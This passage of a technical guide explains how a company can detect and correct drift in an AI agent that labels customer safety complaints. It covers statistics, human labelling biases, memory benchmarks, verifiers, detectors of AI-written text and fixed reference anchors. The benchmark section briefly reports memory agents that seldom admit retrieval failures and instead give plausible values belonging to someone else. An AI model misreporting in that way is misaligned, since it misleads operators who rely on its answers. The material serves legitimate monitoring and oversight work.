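Staff can relabel the week 1 complaints, mixed with recent ones and with dates and earlier labels removed. If they originally marked 50 of the week 1 complaints as safety complaints and now mark 58, their standard has widened. This version of the test always lacks one count, the number of week 30 complaints that staff would have marked as safety complaints in week 1. The nearest substitute is a count by people who know the written definition but have never worked with the agent.

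### How many cases to label

Suppose the agent is known to agree with the agreed labels on a share $p_0$ of cases, and the company wants to notice if agreement falls to $p_1$. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 80%,

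$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.3 + 0.84 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 86.$$

| Agreement falls from 90% to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 316 |
| 80% | 86 |
| 70% | 24 |

These figures apply if the company already knows the 90%. If it has to estimate the 90% from a separate sample, it needs about 200 cases in each sample to detect a fall to 80%.

A convenient rule is to label 100 cases and raise an alarm at 17 or more disagreements. The chance of an alarm is about 2% if agreement is still 90%, and about 81% if agreement has fallen to 80%. With weekly checks, an agent whose agreement stays at 90% would have about a two-in-three chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year, assuming the weeks are independent. The company should therefore confirm an alarm on fresh cases before it changes anything.

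The calculation fails for rare hazards if the company draws its cases at random. Dangers that the reader has to infer, such as the loose battery cover, make up 1% of complaints. A random sample of 86 contains none of them 42% of the time ($0.99^{86}$). Even in a very large sample, overall agreement would fall by only one percentage point if the agent stopped recognising them.

A stratified sample solves this, because the company chooses how many cases to take from each group. With 86 each of injuries, obvious dangers, inferred dangers and ordinary complaints, it needs 344 cases. A random sample would need about 8,600 complaints to include 86 inferred dangers. The chain test described earlier used 20 cases per group, which is enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 60%, but not a much smaller one.

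To estimate overall agreement from a stratified sample, the company weights each group's agreement $a_g$ by its share $W_g$ of incoming complaints:

$$A = \sum_g W_g\,a_g.$$

Suppose agreement is 98% for injuries (2% of the total), 90% for obvious dangers (2%), 60% for inferred dangers (1%) and 99% for ordinary complaints (95%). Overall agreement is then 98.4%. This fairly describes the agent's average week, but the 60% for inferred dangers is the figure that needs attention.

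### Measures that can stay flat

Many dashboards track measures that don't require labelled cases, such as how often the agent uses each label or how varied its outputs are. The next table compares these with agreement on fixed cases in three situations. In the first, the agent loses all ten inferred dangers. In the second, it also adds ten complaints from customers who feel unsafe giving the company a card number. In the third, the agent is unchanged but the products become twice as dangerous.

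| Measure | Start | Loses 10 | Swaps 10 | Products worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "safety" per 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Variety of "safety" complaints, in bits | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Agreement on 1,000 fixed complaints | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Inferred dangers caught, fixed complaints | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Variety here is the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of "safety" complaints in group $i$. The groups are injuries, obvious dangers and inferred dangers. In the swap, the card complaints replace the inferred dangers. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so replacing one group with another of the same size doesn't change it. The weekly count doesn't change in the swap either, and it doubles in the one situation where the agent is working properly.

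Overall agreement moves in the right direction but hardly at all, because ordinary complaints dominate it. Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In week 12 of the original example, when the agent labelled 20 complaints "safety" instead of 50, observed agreement $p_o$ with the target was 97%. Chance agreement was $0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.95 = 93.2\%$, so kappa fell from 1 in week 1 to 0.56.

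A classifier can score high on fixed cases and still apply uneven standards. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language-model classifiers of hate speech. Each scored above 0.95 on a standard test in balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight. The researchers then kept the wording of a post the same, changed the group it targeted and compared the reasons the models gave. The models' criteria differed greatly between groups. The company could similarly write pairs of complaints that differ only in the product, and check whether a loose cover counts as a danger on a toy but not on a kitchen scale.

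Another common measure uses text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of complaint $x$ and $m_t$ the average embedding of the complaints in the category $E_t$. The cosine distance from the starting category is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{x \in E_t} e(x), \qquad d_t = 1 - \frac{m_0 \cdot m_t}{\lVert m_0\rVert\,\lVert m_t\rVert}.$$

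A category's average embedding can keep the same direction while the category shrinks. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Twenty injuries lie at $(1, 0)$, ten hot plugs at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and ten battery covers at $(0.8, -0.6)$, so their average is $(0.9, 0)$. If the agent drops both the plugs and the covers, the average becomes $(1, 0)$. It points in the same direction as before, so $d_t$ is zero even though the category has lost half its items.

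The energy distance avoids this problem by comparing whole sets of embeddings. Let $X$ and $X'$ be random draws from the old category, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one. Then

$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

which is 0.17 in the example and zero only when the two distributions match. But it still measures the texts and not whether they belong in the category. A new product can increase the distance without any drift, and "may overheat" can lie so close to "overheats" that the distance hardly changes when the agent starts to treat them differently. Embeddings are therefore more useful for choosing which complaints people should read than for deciding whether the category has moved.

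### How human judgement shifts

People's categories can widen simply because examples become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the share of blue dots then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, those participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing equal numbers of blue and purple dots didn't change how they judged them.

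| What changed | People | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | Widened |
| Some had to be consistent, with or without a chance of a $10 bonus | 91 | Widened |
| Blue dots became rare suddenly | 37 | Widened |
| Blue dots became more common | 22 | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 48 | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 84 | Widened |

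The bonus reduced the main statistical estimate of the effect by about 30%, but the instruction to be consistent didn't reduce it on its own. If the company's products became safer, its reviewers might start to mark milder complaints as safety complaints, and the count would hide the improvement.

The participants were all Harvard students, and they never learned whether an answer was right. To test whether feedback matters, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, ran a similar experiment online and analysed data from 51 people, who each did the task with and without feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people widened the category if they had no feedback, as the Harvard students had, but narrowed it if they got feedback after every dot. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar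 results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category when they later did the task without it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. Feedback is therefore not a simple remedy for the company. Reviewers who are told after every complaint that it was probably harmless may start to miss real dangers, just as people searching simulated luggage scans miss weapons when weapons are rare.

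A related study has replicated less well. It found that women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common in the experiment. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats psychology experiments, reran it in 2024 with 201 women. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment rarely showed the bodies that people found most ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

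There is less evidence from machines. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on a similar sequence and found the opposite of the effect in Levari's experiments. When one category was rare, the network recognised 61% of its members and essentially all members of the common category. It had learned from correct labels, so the result resembles that of Lyu's participants who received feedback. But a network this small is weak evidence about a large language model. The company can test its own agent by giving it the same borderline complaints after a run of dangerous ones and after a run of harmless ones.

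For human reviewers, the safest precaution is to keep the mix of cases constant. The company can add old cases to each labelling batch so that the shares of injuries, obvious dangers, inferred dangers and ordinary complaints don't change from month to month. In Levari's experiments, people who saw a constant mix kept applying the same standard.

### What reviewers learn from an AI

A constant mix doesn't protect reviewers from the agent's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

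New participants then did the task with this network. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the network to 56.3% while they worked with it, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Since they gave these answers before seeing the network's, they had absorbed its bias instead of copying individual answers. When other participants did the same with human answers, their bias didn't grow significantly.

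The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%, but when they used random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad. So a slight bias shared by the company's reviewers does more damage when their labels are otherwise inconsistent.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm instead reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The researchers measured equal influence from the two algorithms, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. The company therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they have absorbed the agent's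 standard.

Studies of labelling have found that people agree with a model more often when they see its suggestion before they decide. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigning topics to transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some suggestions may have been improvements, so the rise doesn't measure how many errors the experts adopted. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the model was scored against these labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. The company's reviewers should therefore record their own label before they see the agent's.

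Hiding the labels may not be enough if people are still working out what they mean by the category. *Who Validates the Validators?* had nine developers grade a model's attempts to extract names from 100 tweets. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of error and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but wanted to relax this to most items after seeing how the model behaved. One of these two twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grading doesn't prove that the standard is good. The company should let reviewers propose changes to the definition, but record each change as a decision and relabel the old cases under the new definition.

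### Testing agents over their working life

The crossed test compares two moments. An operator has to test an agent repeatedly to find out when it changed and which part of it is responsible. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called AgingBench, which takes agents through 50 to 200 simulated sessions of work such as planning software or managing a diary. At checkpoints, the agent answers questions about earlier sessions but can't change its memory. A fixed rule, rather than a language model, scores each answer against a key, so the standard can't drift.

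Zhu and colleagues distinguish four causes of decline. An agent can lose facts when it writes or rewrites its memory (compression), confuse similar facts (interference), give an outdated value after a change (revision), or lose knowledge when someone replaces its model or does other maintenance on the system (maintenance). The table shows the first three for five memory systems that use gpt-6-luna, over 50 sessions. Lower values are better.

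| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches raw passages) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Summarize | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Consolidating | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Self-managed notes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| SimpleMem (stores extracted items) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The consolidating memory rarely gave an outdated value but lost nearly all the facts that never changed. The raw passages stayed intact, but the agent often failed to find the right one among similar entries. It seldom reported the failure and usually gave a plausible value that belonged to somebody else, so an operator watching for refusals or obvious errors would notice little. Zhu and colleagues stress that no system was best on every measure, although SimpleMem came close with the newer models.

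The researchers measured the effect of maintenance with paired runs of the same sessions, replacing the model at session 30 in only one run. In the worst case, a consolidating memory's retention of stored facts was 64 percentage points lower than in the run without a replacement. In the best case, retention was 21 points higher, for an agent with self-managed notes. Memories that stored raw passages barely changed. This design is useful for the company because it isolates the effect of one change while the rest of the loop continues.

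To locate a failure, the researchers also asked the same questions under three conditions. The agent first used its own memory and search. Then a perfect search supplied the relevant entries from that memory, and finally the agent received the relevant passages from the original sessions. If $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the accuracies,

$$\text{search error} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{writing error} = A_3 - A_2, \qquad \text{reasoning error} = 1 - A_3.$$

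If the accuracies were 60%, 75% and 95%, for example, search would account for 15 points of the loss, writing for 20 and reasoning for 5. If the complaint agent showed this pattern on battery covers, the company should first restore what the agent's notes had left out. A stronger model would reduce the loss from writing only if it also wrote the notes.

AgingBench tests whether agents remember particular facts, not which cases they put in a category, and its sessions are artificial. The company would have to replace the benchmark's questions with its own stratified complaints. It should also have the agent label the complaints rather than define a safety complaint, because the agent can repeat the same definition while applying it differently. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell across the systems they tested when they replaced a direct question with a task that depended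 on the same fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym.

### Warning signs without tests

Some proposed warning signs would need no labelled cases, but nobody has yet shown that they work. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) proposes four such signs for institutions that use AI to produce knowledge, and states that the article analyses no new data.

The first is that output grows faster than the capacity to check it. If $V_t$ is output and $C_t$ is checking capacity, the sign is a persistently negative value of

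$$R(t) = \frac{dC_t}{dt} - \frac{dV_t}{dt}.$$

The complaint agent would not have triggered this alarm. It handled 1,000 complaints every week while its category narrowed, so $R(t)$ would have stayed at zero if the number of reviewers had been constant.

Another sign is reviewer fatigue, $F_t = L_t/(A_t Q_t)$, where $L_t$ is the load of recycled material, $A_t$ the available attention and $Q_t$ the reviewers' ability to tell good work from bad. Singh treats a value above a field-specific threshold as a warning. The paper specifies tests that could prove each sign wrong, but leaves testing on data to later work.

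Singh's other two signs are less varied text and more overlap between the phrases that different sources use. The experiments on image models described earlier give some support to the first, though the swap in the table above would leave variety unchanged. Overlap looks less dependable, because in Druck and Smith's simulations, repeated runs on the same question about Twitch streamers all collapsed, but each settled on a different set of names.

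Lam and colleagues include a freshness score in their untested framework for agent memory. A note's score falls with the time $\Delta\tau$ since the agent last retrieved it,

$$w = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of the decline and $\kappa$ its shape. Below a threshold, the system removes or archives the note. With $\eta = 10$ weeks and $\kappa = 1$, a note that the agent hasn't needed for 20 weeks scores 0.14. For a user's old address this may be a good reason to check the note. For a hazard that customers report twice a year, a low score reflects only how rare the hazard is, and removing the note could cause the very drift that the company is trying to detect.

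## Choosing and maintaining anchors

The company can learn from a warning sign that its complaint agent has changed, but not where the category should have stayed. For that it needs an anchor, which is something that the loop can't overwrite and that people can use to check or correct the category. No single anchor counters every cause of drift, so the company will need several.

| Anchor | Works best against | Main cost | What it misses |
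|---|---|---|---|
| New cases labelled by staff | A loop that confirms its own labels | Staff time | Rare hazards, drift among reviewers |
| Later injury reports | A category that narrows | Months of delay | Dangers that haven't hurt anyone |
| Verifier | Errors in generated training data | Labelled cases to test it | Errors it shares with the agent |
| Corrector | Errors that build up over rounds | A reliable rule or simulator | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
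| Records and detectors of generated text | Old outputs that pass for fresh data | Lost genuine text | Imitation and light editing |
| Frozen earlier version | Gradual change in notes or model | Running the agent twice | Errors it already had |
| Definition with worked cases | Reinterpretation | A few days of staff time | New hazards |

### Cases and outcomes from outside the loop

The most direct anchor is a supply of new complaints that staff label themselves, which are the fresh data in the earlier formulas for retraining. To keep this data independent of the agent, staff must choose the complaints without using its labels and record their own labels before seeing the agent's. Recall notices and complaints about other manufacturers' products can add examples of hazards that the company's own customers haven't reported yet. Staff spend most of their labeling time on ordinary complaints,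 because only one complaint in a hundred describes a danger that the reader has to infer.

Injury reports don't depend on how anyone reads a complaint. When a customer reports an injury, the company can look up earlier complaints about the same fault and see how the agent labelled them. If the agent had filed complaints about loose battery covers under "other" before a child swallowed a battery, its safety category was too narrow, even if every reviewer had agreed with its labels.

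This check takes little effort, but it is slow. Suppose the agent misses ten battery-cover complaints a week, and each has a 2% chance of preceding a reported injury. The chance of at least one reported injury would reach 95% only after about 150 missed complaints, or 15 weeks, and the injury might come months after the complaint.

Injury reports are also unreliable for identifying false alarms. If the company repairs a scale after a complaint, nobody gets hurt, so a correct label looks like a false alarm. The company also shouldn't train the agent on injuries alone, because that would produce the narrow category it is trying to avoid.

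### How good a verifier has to be

A company that can't label enough cases may let the agent generate its own training data and use a verifier to reject the bad examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate the verifier has to be. Let $p$ be the share of generated labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After filtering, correct labels make up $(1-p)\phi$ of the original data and wrong ones $p\psi$. The correct ones are in the majority as long as $p$ stays below

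$$p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

For a simple classifier with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model's accuracy is 100% below this breakdown point and 0% above it. With finite data, accuracy falls more gradually. The table applies the formula to battery-cover complaints, with invented values for $\phi$ and $\psi$.

| Verifier | Keeps correct labels | Keeps wrong labels | Breakdown point |
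|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A model that reads staff-labelled examples | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A checker that reads the agent's own notes | 30% | 90% | 25% |

The last verifier is worse than having no verifier, because it has learned the same mistake as the agent. The formula also has to hold for each hazard separately. In week 6, only 1% of the agent's labels are wrong, far below any breakdown point in the table, but those errors include every battery cover. Even a perfect verifier couldn't help here, because it would have no correct battery-cover labels to keep.

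Feng and colleagues tested the formula on a model that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are easy to check. The model's first choice was within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the model's own ratings did not reliably identify it. The candidate rated most likely was accurate only 19% of the time. A model trained on ten million unverified answers, 50 times the original training data, still performed worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

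They then let the verifier pass some wrong answers. The new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. A fairly imprecise verifier was therefore good enough for this task, where mistakes vary much more than they do on safety complaints.

A second experiment, on news summaries, showed that a model that writes better isn't necessarily a better verifier. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but a model trained on the Llama-2 summaries that Llama-3 selected was about as good as one trained on a random selection. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a better model. A company should therefore estimate $\phi$ and $\psi$ from cases that staff have labelled, instead of assuming that its most capable model is the best verifier.

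These experiments covered a single round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They proved that, in linear regression, the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, which they call the verifier's knowledge centre. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point.

A slightly biased verifier can therefore look excellent at first. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 complaints are safety complaints, that the verifier's own standard would give 44, and that the agent starts at 68. If each round closes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's standard, the agent's count after $t$ rounds is

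$$44 + 24 \times 0.8^{t}.$$

The count of safety complaints reaches the correct figure of 50 after about six rounds and falls to 44.3 after 20. An auditor who checked the count in round six would find it correct and might approve the verifier for permanent use.

When Yi and colleagues retrained an image model on its own handwritten digits, it improved at first and then plateaued. They started with 500 real images, and in each round a verifier selected the most realistic tenth of the generated ones. After 40 rounds, the model's error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the model still benefited from them indirectly. With less-trained verifiers, the model plateaued earlier or got worse. The verifier also more often rejected digits that were harder to generate, so the researchers kept a fixed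 quota of each digit. The company would need a similar quota for each type of hazard.

Verifiers also supply rewards in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop learning or make the model collapse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of groups of attempts kept the average score within one percentage point of normal, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost three points. When a small language model judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 for real tests and 0.87 for a larger judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier's errors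 also shift as the model improves, so the company has to measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ again after each new version.

### Correcting outputs instead of rejecting them

A corrector repairs a faulty output before it re-enters the loop. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, describe an ideal corrector that mixes the current model's distribution $p_\theta$ with that of the best available model, $p_{\theta^*}$:

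$$\pi_\gamma p_\theta = \frac{p_\theta + \gamma\,p_{\theta^*}}{1+\gamma}.$$

A strength of $\gamma = 0$ leaves the output alone, and a very large $\gamma$ replaces it with ideal output. With $k$ generated items per real one, and a model that can fit the data perfectly, their theorem limits the error that remains after each round to a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{k}{1-k}$$

of the previous error, plus an error from finite data and imperfect training. (This is a looser bound than the one given earlier for uncorrected loops.) For $k = 0.4$, the fraction is 0.67 without correction and 0.33 with $\gamma = 1$. After five rounds, at most 13% of the original error remains in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

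No real corrector has access to the best model, so it needs a substitute. For handwritten digits, Gillman and colleagues computed 16 typical images of each digit from real data and replaced every generated image with the nearest one. After 50 rounds with 1.5 generated images per real one, the digits were still legible, while an uncorrected loop produced many illegible ones. But this corrector would be dangerous for rare cases. If the company replaced each generated complaint with the nearest of a few typical ones, complaints about loose battery covers might become complaints about broken lids.

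The main experiment used a physics simulator to correct generated human movements, such as a foot that sank through the floor. With only 64 real movements and an equal number of generated ones in each round, the uncorrected model collapsed within 50 rounds. The corrected model performed almost as well as one trained only on real data. The simulator worked because the laws of physics don't change with the model's output. The company has a few rules of this kind. For example, its product database could correct a note that mentions a battery in a kettle that doesn't have one. But the database can't determine whether a loose cover is dangerous, so a corrector is better at preventing factual errors in notes than at preventing drift in a category's boundary.

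### Finding and marking generated text

An operator who adds outside text to dilute a system's own outputs may unknowingly add AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 12% on the most central websites, such as large platforms and institutions, and 28% on the least connected ones, such as small businesses and personal sites.

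Detectors can remove much of this text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend setting an acceptable error rate before choosing a detector. Of the products they tested, only Pangram could keep false positives (human texts flagged as AI) to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. A 2025 brief of the same title from their university's economics institute, BFI, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

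The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026.

| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

If 24% of a collection were AI text that imitates particular authors, filtering with the first detector would reduce that share to about 3%. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations.

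General-purpose models have since caught up with the specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. But when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text, the leading models recognised the AI wording only 77% to 81% of the time.

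These mixed texts matter most to the company. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a hot plug is still describing a real plug, so the company would lose independent evidence if it deleted every complaint with AI wording. A reviewer who copies the agent's label adds no independent evidence, even though the reviewer is human. The company should therefore ask where the report of the danger came from, and a detector of AI prose provides only indirect evidence of that.

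Small changes in policy can also greatly increase false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the false-positive rate for single essays rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts from GPTZero as AI use. It rose further when they combined all of an applicant's essays. To find the rate for its own texts, the company can run a detector on complaints from before 2022, a method that Visokay and colleagues used for web pages. Suppose the detector flags 2% of those and 9% of recent complaints, and is known to catch 90% of generated ones. The true recent share is then about

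$$\frac{0.09-0.02}{0.90-0.02} \approx 8\%.$$

The same error rates may not hold for whole collections. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) used 15 reference documents per subject to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean text, but in three of six subjects they flagged 21%. With thresholds based on a separate set of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every subject. In a very small training test, removing more text than was actually generated began to delete the facts the model was supposed to learn. A gentler option is to make suspect texts less likely to be selected. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) did this with a detector's confidence scores and prevented collapse in two small models.

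Generated text is easier to identify if the system marks it as it writes. Xie and Hu list watermarks among the ways to filter out generated data. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one half. A person writing 100 words would use about 50 favoured words by chance, and would use 70 or more in only about four of every 100,000 texts. A model that picks favoured words 75% of the time would reach 70 in about 90% of texts. If someone then rewrote half of the words, that rate would drop to about 7%. The company doesn't need a watermark for its own notes and labels, because it can record their source in a separate field. A watermark would help if customers copied passages from its help articles into their complaints.

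### A frozen earlier version

A frozen comparator is a saved version of the agent that labels new complaints but never learns from them. It counters gradual change and provides the old version needed for the crossed test, but it is most useful for choosing which complaints staff should read. In week 12, the current agent and the week 1 version disagree on 30 of 1,000 complaints. Staff who read those 30 see every hazard the agent has dropped, while a random sample of 30 would include about one such hazard.

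As in the crossed test, the company must save everything that affects the labels. Running two versions doubles the cost of labelling, unless the company compares them only on a sample. A frozen version keeps its original mistakes, so the two versions will agree on any hazard that both miss. The frozen version also becomes less useful as products change. If the company starts selling induction hobs, the current version may correctly label complaints that the frozen one mislabels.

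A fixed reference can also pull a system back automatically. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a filter on labelled early data to select generated examples that move the model's estimate towards one based on good examples. In one dimension, let $e_t$ be the distance from the reference, $b$ the strength of the pull, and $\xi_t$ random noise with variance $v$. Then

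$$e_{t+1} = (1-b)\,e_t + \xi_t, \qquad \text{long-run variance} = \frac{v}{1-(1-b)^2}.$$

With no pull, the variance grows without limit. With $b = 0.2$, it levels off at about $2.8v$. Han and colleagues claim that the error disappears entirely with a constant number of examples per round, but their theorem assumes that the noise shrinks to zero, which usually requires more and more examples. Realistically, the pull limits how far the system can drift. If the reference is wrong, the filter will keep the system close to that error.

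### A definition with worked cases

The agent's definition of a safety complaint, "a report of a risk of injury", never changed, but it was short enough to allow several readings. Worked cases can rule some of them out. As the two-reading example showed, a complaint about a scalded hand doesn't settle whether an injury is required, because it counts as a safety complaint either way. The most useful cases fall just inside or just outside the category, ideally in pairs with one on each side.

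| Complaint | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My two-year-old can open the battery cover." | safety | A child could swallow the battery. Nobody has to be hurt yet. |
| "The battery cover is scratched." | other | The battery is still out of reach. |
| "The blender lid flies off while it's running." | safety | The customer could touch the blades. |
| "The blender lid rattles." | other | The lid stays on. |
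| "I don't feel safe giving you my card number." | other | The product can't cause this harm. |

The reasons help the agent and new reviewers apply the definition to products not in the table. Writing 20 such cases might take a few days, and the agent must not be able to edit them. The main danger is that the agent treats the list as complete, as it did with burns, cuts and shocks. Tests should use different complaints, including some that share wording with a worked case but have the opposite label. "The lid rattles, then comes off over the blades" would catch an agent that had only linked rattling with "other".

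### How anchors fail

All of these anchors can stop working while the company still trusts them. A reference set may leak into training by accident. If its cases are real complaints, copies probably remain in the archive from which the agent retrieves examples. Suppose 30 of 100 reference cases have leaked. If the agent labels all of those correctly but only 80% of the others, it will score 86%. The company should remove reference complaints and near-copies from anything the agent can read. It should also keep a second, sealed set that it uses rarely. A large gap between the two scores suggests a leak.

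The company can also overfit its notes to a reference set that hasn't leaked. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the notes that each label 85% of complaints correctly, and picks the one that scores best on 100 reference cases. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 92% by chance alone. The more often the company repeats this, the more its notes will fit the peculiarities of those 100 cases. It should use one set to choose the notes and another to decide whether to adopt them.

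Products change too, so an old set slowly stops representing the work, but replacing it all at once would break the comparison with earlier months. The standard solution in educational testing is to include some questions from the old exam, known as anchor items, in the new version. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchor items but worse on the rest, the new questions are harder. If they do worse on both, the students are weaker. Test makers also watch each anchor item, since one that suddenly becomes much easier than the others may have leaked.

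The company could replace ten of its 100 reference cases each quarter and have the same version of the agent label both the old ten and the new ten. If the agent gets nine of the old ones right and seven of the new ones, the overall score will fall by two points because of the new cases, not drift.

The most serious failure is an anchor that preserves a bad decision. Suppose five reviewers consider a complaint about a pan whose coating flakes into food, and three vote for "other". If the company stores only the majority label, it will count a reasonable alternative as an error in every later version of the agent. The company should store the votes and leave disputed cases out of the agreement score until someone settles them. A frozen version, a verifier or a written definition can preserve a mistake in the same way, so the company needs a procedure for revising its anchors.

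### Changing a category on purpose

When the United States began to classify deaths under the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) in 1999, the meaning of many causes of death changed overnight. To connect the old statistics with the new, the National Center for Health Statistics took deaths from 1996 and coded them under both ICD-9 and ICD-10. For each cause it calculated a comparability ratio:

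$$C = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under the new rules}}{\text{deaths assigned to it under the old rules}}.$$

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was about 0.70, so a thousand deaths attributed to these illnesses under the old rules became about 700 under the new ones. This was mainly because more of these deaths were now attributed to an underlying disease that had led to the pneumonia. Anyone who compared the published totals without adjusting for this ratio would have seen a large improvement in health that hadn't happened.

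The company can do the same if it decides to count flaking coatings as a risk of injury but not burns from food at a normal serving temperature. Staff label one week's complaints under both the old and new definitions.

| | New: safety | New: other |
|---|---|---|
| Old: safety | 48 | 2 |
| Old: other | 12 | 938 |

The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. If the agent records 66 safety complaints in the first week under the new definition, the company should compare that with 60, not 50. The ratio is uncertain, because the net increase of 10 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{12+2} \approx 4$. It also depends on the mix of products, so the company should recalculate it if the mix changes a lot. The company should also keep the whole table, since equal numbers of complaints moving in and out of the category would give a ratio of 1 and hide the change.

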